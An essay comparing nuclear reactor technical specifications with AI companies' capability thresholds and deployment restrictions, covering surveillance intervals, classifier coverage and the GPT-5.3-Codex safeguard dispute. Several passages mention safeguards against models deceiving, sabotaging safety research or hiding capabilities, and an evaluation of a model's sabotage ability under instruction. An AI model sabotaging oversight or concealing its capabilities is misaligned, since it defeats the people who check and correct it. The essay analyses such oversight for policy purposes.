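# Tripwire conditions on AI deployment and how reliably they are tracked

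## What a tripwire condition is

A tripwire condition is a rule that permits an activity only while a stated limit holds and requires a stated action once a trigger occurs. Nuclear plants, airlines and fuel depots have used such rules for decades. A reactor operator, for example, may run the reactor only while the emergency cooling equipment works, and must repair a failed pump within a fixed time or shut the reactor down. Since 2023, several companies that build advanced AI models have adopted similar rules. A company may release a model as long as the model lacks certain dangerous abilities or certain safeguards are running, and it must take a specified step when that stops being true.

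Such a rule settles a hard question in advance. When a pump breaks, the operators don't have to argue about whether one broken pump justifies stopping a plant that earns money every hour, because engineers decided that when they wrote the rule. But the rule has no effect until somebody finds out that the pump is broken.

A complete condition has six parts. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps. The limit is that both pumps can deliver a given flow of water, and the trigger is one of them losing that ability. Surveillance is a scheduled test of whether the limit still holds, say a trial run every three months. The required action is to repair the pump or, failing that, to shut down the reactor. The completion time is how long the operator has to do this, say 72 hours. The record covers the tests, the trigger and the response. Without it, nobody outside the control room could tell whether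 the operator followed the rule.

If the pump seizes the day after a trial run, the plant operates outside its limit for almost three months without anyone knowing. The time between the trigger and its discovery is the undetected period.

### The reactor rule

The US version of the rule dates from 1968 and is in title 10, section 50.36 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Each power reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set the plant's limits, tests and required actions. These include the limiting conditions for operation, which define the lowest equipment performance at which the reactor may run without further steps. When a plant does not meet one of these conditions, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow whatever remedy the specifications permit until the condition is met. Each plant's specifications set the completion times, which the federal rule does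 not include.

A nuclear plant must have limiting conditions for the instruments that detect serious deterioration of the reactor's coolant boundary, for the starting assumptions of the plant's accident analysis, for the main equipment that would contain an accident, and for anything else that experience or risk assessment has shown to matter for public safety. The limits therefore come from an analysis of how an accident would unfold, and the applicant for a licence must submit a summary of the reasons for them.

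A safety limit is more serious than a limiting condition. It is a bound on a process variable that protects one of the physical barriers holding the radioactive material in. If the reactor exceeds it, the operator must shut down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, review and record the cause, and get the Commission's authorisation before restarting. Under a limiting condition, the operator can fix a broken backup pump and carry on without asking. The rules for safety limits are stricter because a breach means a barrier may already be damaged, while a broken backup pump reduces the plant's safety margin. Operators also set automatic protective devices to act before a variable reaches its safety limit, so a plant in good order should never reach it.

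### If-then commitments for AI

In AI policy, this idea is called an if-then commitment. The general form is "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and set it out at length in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He credits the term to another paper.

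Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The capability X is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with. A substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. Once a model has this capability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. A developer who cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor store the model. Karnofsky thinks this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

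Unlike the pump, the example has no completion time, because the safeguards must already be in place when the capability arrives. Surveillance is therefore very important, but it is also difficult. A trial run measures the pump's flow directly, but nobody can do the same for the weapons capability, because that would mean giving a model to novices and seeing whether they build and release a weapon. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as chemistry and biology questions, and reason that a model that does badly on them could not act as an expert adviser. A model that does well, however, may or may not have the weapons capability. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, with the developer acting when tests show that the capability is fairly near, much as a reactor's protective devices act before the safety limit. He concedes that developers will probably never be able to rule out entirely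 that a given model has the capability.

Tripwire conditions appeal partly because people who disagree about AI can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the triggering capability soon also expects strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never come expects little more than some tests. The compromise seems likely to become harder to maintain when easy tests can no longer rule out the capability, since the two sides must then agree on whether the condition has been met.

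Karnofsky did not think voluntary commitments alone would keep risks low, and he argued for regulation in the long run. In the meantime, he allowed for "escape clauses", under which a company may drop its commitments if a rival that does not share them is close to building more capable models. A reactor operator has no such clause and cannot run with a broken pump even if another plant does.

In December 2024 Karnofsky, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposed six capabilities that might deserve a commitment:

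- advising a nonexpert on a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a moderately resourced state programme towards far more damaging weapons of that sort
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state
- speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research itself

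Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion. He left out risks that a cheap safeguard would remove, since a developer can install one now. He uses "tripwire" for the capability alone, while a tripwire condition is the whole rule, including the safeguards and the duty to delay.

### Thresholds and restrictions

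AI companies attach two kinds of conditions to their models. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. The company tests whether a model has reached it. A deployment restriction is a standing limit on who may use a model, for what, or with which safeguards running. It has to hold at all times, everywhere users can access the model. One common safeguard is a blocking classifier, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs and stops dangerous exchanges. If the classifier runs on a company's own app but not on another service that offers the same model, the company has a coverage gap.

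When a model crosses a threshold, the developer must often bring a restriction into force. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 combined the threshold and the restriction in one provision. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could deploy a model that was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold once the required safeguards were in place. So a company can test a model properly, declare the threshold crossed, install the classifier, and still break its own condition a month later because someone switched the classifier off. Such safeguards resemble the reactor pump mainly because they have to keep working.

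A model can cross a threshold after release, so thresholds also need repeated checks. Karnofsky points out that a model which seemed harmless in testing may show a dangerous capability when someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools.

A pause is not by itself a tripwire condition. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) did not tie the pause to any threshold. Anthropic also announced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained AI to research future models. This wait restricts deployment inside the company, and anyone with access to the dates could check it.

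### Which thresholds companies have declared reached

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards they require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with such policies as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds and nine state when the developer would halt deployment, but only eight do both and so amount to a tripwire condition. Those of Magic, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA lack at least one of these elements. OpenAI's framework was then at version 2 and Google DeepMind's at version 3.0. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

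OpenAI and Anthropic have declared the following thresholds reached, or act as if models had reached them:

- **OpenAI, cybersecurity, "High".** A High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deployment. OpenAI first treated a launch as High in February 2026, as a precaution, according to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex.
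- **OpenAI, cybersecurity, "Critical".** A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat without precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at this level in September 2026, in a post titled *Path to Astra*.
- **Anthropic, non-novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1).** The threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic already runs the matching protections, classifiers among them, and in version 3.4 it promises to maintain or improve them.
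- **Anthropic, automated research.** One way to meet this threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automated research. Nicholas Zinner, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), quotes a share-offering document of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared the threshold met. The company based this on what it expected of future models. A day earlier it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

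The consequences of a declaration vary a good deal. For each threshold in version 3.4, Anthropic separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own. The policy does include a completion time, because Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so a slow decision also delays the deadline. A reactor, by contrast, falls below its limiting condition when the pump fails, whether or not anyone has determined that it has.

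Anthropic's policy also contains nothing like a safety limit. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the model next. In some cases the board and a separate trust must approve as well. The company doesn't need any outside body's consent to resume after a pause, although state and EU law now impose some duties on it.

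### How a condition fails

A tripwire condition can fail in four ways. The wording may be so unclear that people cannot agree on whether the trigger has occurred. The trigger may occur without anyone noticing. The people responsible may know it has occurred and not act. Or they may change the rule.

Anthropic's November declaration shows how easily a tripwire's wording can cause problems. Version 3.4 requires the company to obtain a full external review whenever a significantly redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic has now declared that threshold met based on future models, while maintaining that its newest released model has not crossed it. It is hard to tell from the text whether the review requirement now applies.

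Anthropic's models may also have crossed the same threshold without anyone noticing for a while. In November 2026 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that they had not. Anthropic has told investors that it has previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred. If the models did cross the threshold undetected, nobody can say with confidence when they did so.

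A company may fail to act on a tripwire because stopping costs money immediately, while the harm it would prevent might never have happened. A company that ignores its own voluntary threshold is also accountable mostly to itself, unlike a reactor operator, who must answer to a regulator for ignoring a broken pump. Karnofsky wrote that one should not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

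Changing the rule is the hardest failure to judge, because many changes are sensible. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the end of its three-month interval. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. The lapse was tiny and the reason is fair, but the same delay would no longer break the rule. The February 2026 rewrite went much further and dropped the earlier policy's commitment to pause, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic keeps old versions of the policy online, so outsiders can at least compare them with the current one.

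## Writing a condition that can be tracked

Unclear wording is the easiest failure of a tripwire condition to prevent, because its writers can fix it before anything has gone wrong. The US nuclear industry still took decades to make its wording clear. The *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says that each plant at first had its own style of technical specifications, and that plant staff and government inspectors came to interpret the requirements very differently. The NRC introduced standard texts in the 1970s and a clearer version in the 1990s. The newer texts set out the response to each failure in three columns: the plant's condition, the required action and the completion time.

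The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse reactors (fifth revision, 2021) are a template and are not binding on their own. A plant must follow its own version once the NRC has written it into the plant's licence. In *Turkey Point Nuclear Generating Unit Nos. 3 and 4*, Mahoney (2023) notified the owner of two Florida reactors that their licences had been changed in this way. The old specifications stayed in force until the owner had finished switching to the new ones.

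### One generator out of order

Specification 3.8.1 in the Westinghouse text covers a plant's alternating-current power. A reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel even after it has shut down. If the grid fails, diesel generators supply it.

The limit requires two working circuits from the grid and two working diesel generators. At some plants it also includes the automatic load sequencers, which connect equipment to a generator in a set order. The limit applies in modes 1 and 2, when the chain reaction is running, and in modes 3 and 4, when it has stopped but the plant is still hot. Once the plant is cold or refuelling (modes 5 and 6), a separate specification requires only one circuit and one generator.

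When one generator is inoperable, meaning that it cannot do its safety job, the operators have four things to do:

- **Within 1 hour, and every 8 hours after that,** they check that the grid circuits have power and that the breakers are in the right position. The plant now leans more heavily on the grid.
- **Within 4 hours of finding a second fault on the other side of the plant,** they declare the matching equipment inoperable. Each generator backs up one of two duplicate sets of safety equipment. If generator A is down and pump B is broken, a grid failure would leave pump A without power and pump B useless, so the operators must stop counting pump A as available.
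- **Within 24 hours,** they either establish that the second generator does not share the fault or start it to see. Bad fuel, for example, could stop both.
- **Within 72 hours,** they repair the broken generator.

The template gives the 24 hours in square brackets, which means that a plant may have a different figure. To pass the start-up test, the generator must settle between 3,740 and 4,580 volts and between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz. These limits are also in brackets.

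Suppose the operators discover the failure at 8 a.m. on Monday. They must check the grid circuits by 9 a.m. and deal with the possible shared fault by 8 a.m. on Tuesday. If the generator still doesn't work at 8 a.m. on Thursday, they must have the reactor in mode 3 by 2 p.m. and in mode 4 by 8 p.m.

These countdowns start when the problem is discovered. If a generator broke three weeks earlier, the plant still has the full 72 hours, even though it has been below its limit for those three weeks.

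The time allowed shrinks as the plant loses more of its supply:

| What has failed | Time to restore |
|---|---|
| One grid circuit | 72 hours |
| One generator | 72 hours |
| Both grid circuits | 24 hours to restore one |
| One grid circuit and one generator | 12 hours to restore either |
| Both generators | 2 hours to restore one |
| Three or more sources | None: start shutting down |

A plant already running may use its 72 hours, but one that is shut down may not start up with a broken diesel generator. For many other systems, operators can justify starting up with a fault by doing a risk assessment, but a note at the top of specification 3.8.1 rules this out for the diesel generators.

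### States that nobody foresaw

No author can list every combination of faults. For example, the template has an action for one failed load sequencer but none for two. Rule 3.0.3 covers such gaps. It applies when the plant is outside a limit and the specification provides no action, when the operators have not completed the action in time and nothing else covers the case, or when the specification explicitly requires it, as it does after the loss of three power sources.

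Under rule 3.0.3, operators must begin shutting down within one hour and reach mode 3 within 7 hours, mode 4 within 13 and mode 5 within 37, all counted from the start of that first hour. They may stop the shutdown once they fix the problem. The limits for modes 3 and 4 are one hour longer than in the ordinary generator shutdown, which gives staff time to prepare for an unplanned shutdown.

Under the default, a gap in the text does not give permission to continue. The individual specifications state exceptions, including one for the spent fuel pool, where shutting down the reactor would not correct the fault.

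A default of this kind is easy to write, and it removes most of the advantage that an operator could get from a gap. But shutting down a reactor or withdrawing a product for a trivial reason can also cause harm. Covering the foreseeable cases properly reduces that risk, because the default then seldom applies.

### Where the numbers come from

The limits come from the plant's safety analysis. In the NRC manual's example, the analysis assumes that coolant pressure never exceeds 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specification sets the limit at 1,325.

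The 2005 edition of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse plants includes a volume, the "bases", that explains the limits, and a reader can use it to recalculate the one on coolant pressure. The coolant system has a design pressure of 2,500 pounds per square inch, which an engineering code allows the plant to exceed by at most 10 percent, for a maximum of 2,750. The specification states pressure relative to the surrounding air, so subtracting about 15 gives 2,735, the limit in the current template. The limit on fuel overheating requires at least a 95 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence, that the hottest fuel rod does not reach the point where steam insulates it from the cooling water.

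The completion times have a looser basis. Operators who exceed a safety limit on the reactor core have one hour to correct it and shut down. The 2005 bases give no calculation for the hour, and justify it by the importance of leaving the dangerous state and the lower chance of fuel damage. For electrical supplies, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Availability of Electric Power Sources* (1974) describes the restrictions the regulator's staff would accept. The round figures of 72, 24 and 12 hours also look like engineering judgement.

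Some plants, including Turkey Point, now have NRC approval to use their own risk models instead of judgement to justify a repair time longer than the printed one, up to 30 days. If something else breaks unexpectedly in the meantime, the operator must recalculate within 12 hours, or within the printed time if that is shorter. The template doesn't allow this extension when both generators are out.

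### When a limit proves too lax

A nuclear plant can comply fully with its licence and still be unsafe, because safety analyses contain mistakes. The industry's term for a limit that is too weak is "nonconservative technical specification". The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Licensee Actions to Address Nonconservative Technical Specifications* (2016), guidance from the industry's trade association, defines it as an existing requirement that does not protect the assumptions or conclusions of the safety analysis or the bases. For example, an engineer might correct an old calculation and find that a diesel generator burns more fuel than previously thought. The tank may then hold the required amount of fuel and still run out too early.

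The operator should first check immediately whether the plant is actually safe, because complying with the weak limit does not show that it is. If the generator cannot do its job on the fuel it has, it is inoperable and the usual deadlines begin. The operator then imposes a stricter limit through the plant's own procedures, and some plants insert a coloured page into the specifications so that nobody relies on the old number. The operator usually fixes the limit permanently by amending the licence, but can sometimes redo the analysis and show that the existing limit is adequate.

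The procedure works in only one direction, so an operator who finds that a limit is stricter than necessary must keep obeying it until the NRC agrees to change it. This is sensible because the people who run a plant find it easier to believe that a limit is too strict than too lenient.

The last step is the weak point. The rules require "prompt" correction but don't define the word. One operator decided in October 2009 that its limits on reactor pressure and temperature were too weak, and brought in stricter ones by procedure. By November 2013 it had neither done the new calculation nor asked for an amendment. Another found in 2006 that its diesel generator test permitted a wider frequency range than its load calculations assumed, so a generator could pass the test while running outside the assumed range. In 2011 the NRC recorded a "noncited violation", one without a formal citation, because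 the operator had not corrected this promptly. Both cases ended in the mildest grade of finding. The interim controls presumably explain some of the delay, because they remove the danger and leave only the paperwork to finish.

### Exact limits without an exact analysis

AI companies have no calculation like the one that produces 2,735, because nobody can calculate how capable a model must be before it contributes to a catastrophe. A sceptic can therefore object that every AI threshold is a guess, and that the reactor format would only make the guess look scientific.

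OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, defines "High" cybersecurity capability as removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI looked at past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. It matched a benchmark to each skill, but concedes that a model could excel on all three benchmarks without having High capability. The simulated networks used in testing, for example, are tidier than real ones and lack the defences of a hardened target.

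Some analysis supports the threshold, though it is far from an engineering calculation. OpenAI still derived a usable trigger from it. The company set pass marks, which it calls canary thresholds, and treats a model that meets all of them as High because it can no longer rule High out. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, while GPT-5.3-Codex met every pass mark. On the benchmark that OpenAI links to consistency, the two models scored 87 and 90 percent respectively. If the pass mark lies between those scores, its exact position is somewhat arbitrary, but anyone who has the results and the mark can tell whether a model passed.

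People can tell when a precautionary limit has been crossed even if it is unclear whether the limit is in the right place. The 72-hour limit for a diesel generator may be too generous or too strict, but two engineers with a clock will agree on when it has passed.

The objection is still partly valid when it comes to correcting mistakes. A nuclear operator discovers that a limit is too lax by comparing it with the safety analysis. Without such an analysis, a lax threshold can go unnoticed until something bad happens. An AI company can reduce this problem by publishing the assumption behind each threshold, for example that a model which fails the consistency benchmark cannot sustain a large attack. If someone later shows that such a model can sustain one, the company knows its threshold is wrong.

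### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The model that set off OpenAI's carefully built trigger, released in early February 2026, also led to a dispute over what the trigger required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, for models with high cybersecurity risk, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards meant to keep the AI from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore breached a framework that California's SB 53 obliges it to follow.

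OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the clause in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, explaining that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this autonomy.

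On the Midas Project's reading, the High designation alone is the trigger, and it clearly occurred. OpenAI made the designation only as a precaution, but the system card describes this as "activating the associated safeguards", so a precautionary designation counts. The cyber safeguards in the card are mostly meant to stop malicious users, and include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, penalising accounts and checking identities. The model also runs in a sandbox that blocks network access by default, which might hamper a misbehaving model, but users can relax it. OpenAI may have had other protections that it did not publish. But it argued that misalignment safeguards were not required, when it would have been easier to point to them if they had been in place. On this reading, OpenAI probably broke its own condition on the day of release.

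OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to carry through a plan of its own. But it is hard to tell whether a model has met the second half of the trigger, long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed. It also said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

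The system card contains evidence for and against long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80 percent of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance across them suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". One scenario required the model to keep control of a machine over an unreliable connection, with a lot of guessing and waiting, which no earlier model had managed reliably. But the model solved none of the scenarios in a separate set of multi-stage attacks run by the security firm Irregular. Improved autonomy may still fall well short of long-range autonomy, and nobody can tell whether it does without a stated threshold.

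OpenAI also applied opposite standards of proof to the two halves of the condition. It acted on cyber capability because it could not rule the danger out, but held back on autonomy because tests had not shown the danger to be present. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the absence of autonomy when an earlier, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. If OpenAI had applied its cyber standard to autonomy, it would have had a hard time avoiding the safeguards even under its own reading of the condition.

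A finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, makes the lenient standard harder to defend. The model's average best score on a set of sabotage tasks was 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model cannot do. The evidence is limited because Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage, the tasks were short, and the model seldom deceived anyone unprompted.

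Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This seems right whichever reading the drafters intended, because OpenAI interpreted its own rule in the same document that announced the model, when it had the most to lose from the strict reading. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

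The reactor format's explicit AND would have prevented the argument. The NRC's specifications put AND and OR in capitals and include a section that explains their use with worked examples. One failed grid circuit, one failed generator, and "one circuit AND one generator" are three separate conditions, the last with its own 12-hour limit. OpenAI could have written "High cyber capability AND long-range autonomy", followed by a test for each. It could also have adopted a default like rule 3.0.3, so that in an unclear case the safeguards apply until someone amends the text.

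### A classifier condition in the reactor format

The following condition is an illustration, not any company's policy, and all its times are placeholders. It concerns a classifier that blocks biological weapons content and must run on every route to a model, here called Model M. Anthropic has had a real classifier lapse, so the case is practical.

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Limit | On every route to Model M, the classifier screens all inputs AND all outputs, AND can stop the exchange. |
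| Applies | Whenever anyone, including staff, can send Model M a request. |
| Trigger | Model M can answer a request on any route where the limit does not hold, whatever the cause. |
| Owner | The safety engineer on duty, who may close any route without asking for permission. |
| Test | Every day, AND after every software change, send a fixed set of forbidden requests down each route. The classifier must stop all of them. |
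| One route fails | Close that route within 15 minutes, AND test all other routes within 1 hour. Reopen it only after it passes the test. |
| Two or more routes fail | Close all routes within 1 hour. |
| Default: missed deadline, OR any state not listed | Close all routes within 1 hour. Reopen each one only after it passes the test. |
| Record | Log the last passed test, the discovery, each action and its time. |

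The time limit runs from discovery, as it does for the generator, but is much shorter. An operator with one broken generator has 72 hours largely because the other one still works. An unscreened route has no second classifier, so it is closer to a plant that has lost both generators and has two hours. A company could reasonably allow itself longer if it ran an independent backup classifier on every route, and it might also want to if hospitals or other critical users depended on the route.

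Testing the other routes within an hour is modelled on the check for a shared fault in the second generator. If a software update disabled the classifier in the company's app, it may have done the same on a cloud partner's service. The words "any route" cover access that the company has forgotten about, such as an old test account or a customised copy of the model. The daily test would miss such routes, so the company would need to search for them separately. If the classifier wasn't working on one of them, the trigger would still have occurred, and the company couldn't argue afterwards that the rule covered only the routes on its list.

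The reactor table has no row for an owner because the licence already makes one company responsible for the whole plant. Inside an AI company, one team may run the classifier, another the app, and a third the link to a cloud partner, and each could assume that another will act. The owner needs the power to close a route without anyone else's approval, because 15 minutes is too short to hold a meeting.

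The company would also need a way to correct placeholder values such as deadlines. If it learned that a determined user could extract dangerous instructions in ten minutes, it should shorten the deadline the same day by internal order and set a date for amending the published text, so that the amendment does not take years.

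## Choosing how often to test for the trigger

The illustrative classifier condition requires a daily test, while a reactor operator might test a pump every three months. Frequent testing shortens the time a fault can go undetected, but each test takes staff time and may put the equipment out of action. For a fault with no outward sign, such as a seized standby pump, a short calculation shows how much risk remains under a given test schedule.

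### The arithmetic of a hidden fault

Suppose a pump fails at random, on average λ times a year, and only a test every T years can reveal a failure. A failure can go undetected for anywhere from almost no time, if it happens just before a test, to nearly T years, if it happens just after one, so the average is T/2 years.

The chance that the pump fails between two tests is about λT, so the expected broken time per interval is λT × T/2. Dividing by the length of the interval gives the fraction of time for which the pump is broken without anyone knowing:

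**fraction ≈ λT/2**

A pump that fails once in ten years has a λ of 0.1. With monthly tests, it has an undetected failure 0.4 percent of the time, or about a day and a half per year. With tests every 18 months, this rises to 7.5 percent, or 27 days per year. The formula is an approximation for small λT. The exact expression, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), gives 7.1 percent for the 18-month interval.

More frequent testing always lowers the fraction given by this formula, but the formula leaves out the time the pump is out of service for testing. If each test takes a time d, that adds a fraction d/T. The sum of the two fractions is lowest when T = √(2d/λ). If a test takes four hours, the best interval for this pump is about 35 days. Daily testing would put it out of service for a sixth of the time.

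A plant with two such pumps can also benefit from testing them on different dates. If staff test both every 18 months on the same day, both pumps are broken at once about 0.75 percent of the time. Keeping the 18-month interval but testing one pump nine months after the other reduces this to about 0.47 percent without adding any tests. Both figures assume that the pumps fail independently, which is not true if, say, both use the same contaminated oil.

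### What the test covers

The formula also assumes that a test reveals every fault. A short trial run may show that a pump starts, but not that it can run for a day at full flow. Suppose the monthly test reveals 90 percent of failures, and engineers find the other 10 percent only when they take the pump apart every ten years. The first group leaves the pump in undetected failure for 0.09 × (1/12)/2, or about 0.4 percent, of the time. The second adds 0.01 × 10/2, or 5 percent. The total is about 5.4 percent, roughly 13 times as much as with a perfect monthly test.

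| Schedule | Time in undetected failure |
|---|---|
| Monthly test revealing 90 percent of failures, overhaul every 10 years | 5.4% |
| The same test, run weekly | 5.1% |
| The same monthly test, overhaul every 5 years | 2.9% |
| Monthly test revealing 99 percent of failures, overhaul every 10 years | 0.9% |

Running the weak test four times as often hardly helps, while a better test removes most of the problem. A test's coverage can therefore matter more than its frequency. Some real industrial faults went unnoticed for years because the routine test could not detect them.

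A daily test of the classifier finds a failure on a known route within a day, and after 12 hours on average. If the company looks for forgotten routes only once a year, a failure on one of them lasts six months on average, even if the company tests the known routes every hour. Sampling live traffic may catch some of these failures sooner.

### When a reactor test is late

Tests are sometimes late even on a good schedule, for example because other maintenance is in the way that day. In the template specifications for Westinghouse reactors, a late test counts as failing to meet the limit itself, so without some tolerance it would start the same countdown as a broken pump. The NRC provides this tolerance in surveillance rules 3.0.2 and 3.0.3. Surveillance rule 3.0.3 is separate from the default shutdown rule for limiting conditions, which is also numbered 3.0.3.

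Surveillance rule 3.0.2 lets staff wait up to 1.25 times the stated interval between tests. Under the template, they must move each control rod every 92 days to show that it is not stuck, so they can wait up to 115 days. The extension does not apply to actions required only once or to the first in a series of repeated checks. For example, when a generator fails, operators must first check the grid circuits within an hour, but they can extend the later eight-hour intervals to ten hours.

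The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005) argues that the extension does not significantly reduce reliability, since the most probable result of any test is a pass. The formula roughly supports this, because the extension raises the time spent in undetected failure by at most a quarter, from 7.5 to 9.4 percent for the pump with an 18-month test. But each interval starts from the date of the last actual test, so a plant that used the extension every time would have a longer interval. The NRC therefore says that plants should not use the extension repeatedly just for convenience, except for intervals tied to refuelling.

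Surveillance rule 3.0.3 applies when staff discover that they have missed a test. They may then delay declaring the limit unmet for 24 hours or one normal interval, whichever is longer, counted from the discovery. If they should have moved the rods by day 115 and notice on day 130 that they did not, they can delay the declaration until day 222. In the worst case, a rod that stuck just after the last test would by then have been stuck for more than seven months, although the normal interval is three months.

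Staff may use this delay only if they reasonably expect the equipment to pass. They must evaluate the risk if they wait more than 24 hours, and the NRC expects them to test at the first reasonable opportunity. Every missed test also goes into the plant's corrective action programme. If the equipment fails the test or the delay runs out, the limit is unmet and the usual deadlines begin at once.

The delay used to be much shorter. In Generic Letter 87-09, NRC staff settled on 24 hours because some repair deadlines were too short for a plant to perform the missed test before it had to start shutting down. Later specifications allowed 24 hours or the normal test interval, whichever was less. Davis (2000) sent the NRC an industry proposal for a longer delay. After the operator Exelon applied in November 2001, the NRC changed "less" to "greater" in the licences of the four Byron and Braidwood reactors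 and added the risk evaluation. For a test due every 18 months, this raised the maximum delay from 24 hours to 18 months.

The change is defensible because shutting down a reactor for a test it will probably pass has its own risks. But the tests that plants run least often now get the longest delays, and a hidden fault is already most likely there if failure rates are similar. The risk evaluation helps only if the plant has a good estimate of the failure rate, and the missed test would have helped check that estimate.

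If staff learn between two tests that a pump could not pass, the limit is already unmet, even if the pump passed its last test recently. An AI company could usefully adopt this principle. If a model does badly in a January evaluation but in March displays the ability that evaluators thought it lacked, in a conversation with a user, the company should act then rather than wait for the next scheduled evaluation.

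The intervals can also change. For many of them, the template offers a Surveillance Frequency Control Program as an alternative, under which the plant controls the interval. Nguyen and Kitzmiller, two Westinghouse engineers, describe how a plant can use risk analysis to justify a new interval. A long record of passed tests presumably supports a longer one, since it suggests that λ is low.

### Testing for a capability that keeps growing

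The NRC tolerates late tests because a pump that worked last time will probably work next time. AI capabilities are different because developers are trying to increase them. A company's newest model in July is likely to be more capable than its newest model in January, so a late test is more likely to find that the trigger has been met.

METR measures this growth by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses an 80 percent success rate. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months.

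If the doubling time is D, the task length grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) between two tests.

| Time between evaluations | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 17 times |

These rates measure task length, not danger. A model that can work on software for twice as long is not twice as useful to someone building a weapon, and a dangerous ability may appear suddenly or not at all. The rates also describe growth across successive models, not changes in a single model after its release. A company that evaluates every new model before anyone uses it therefore accounts for much of this growth. Testing at set intervals matters most for models already on the market and for new ones that the company's own staff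 use before release.

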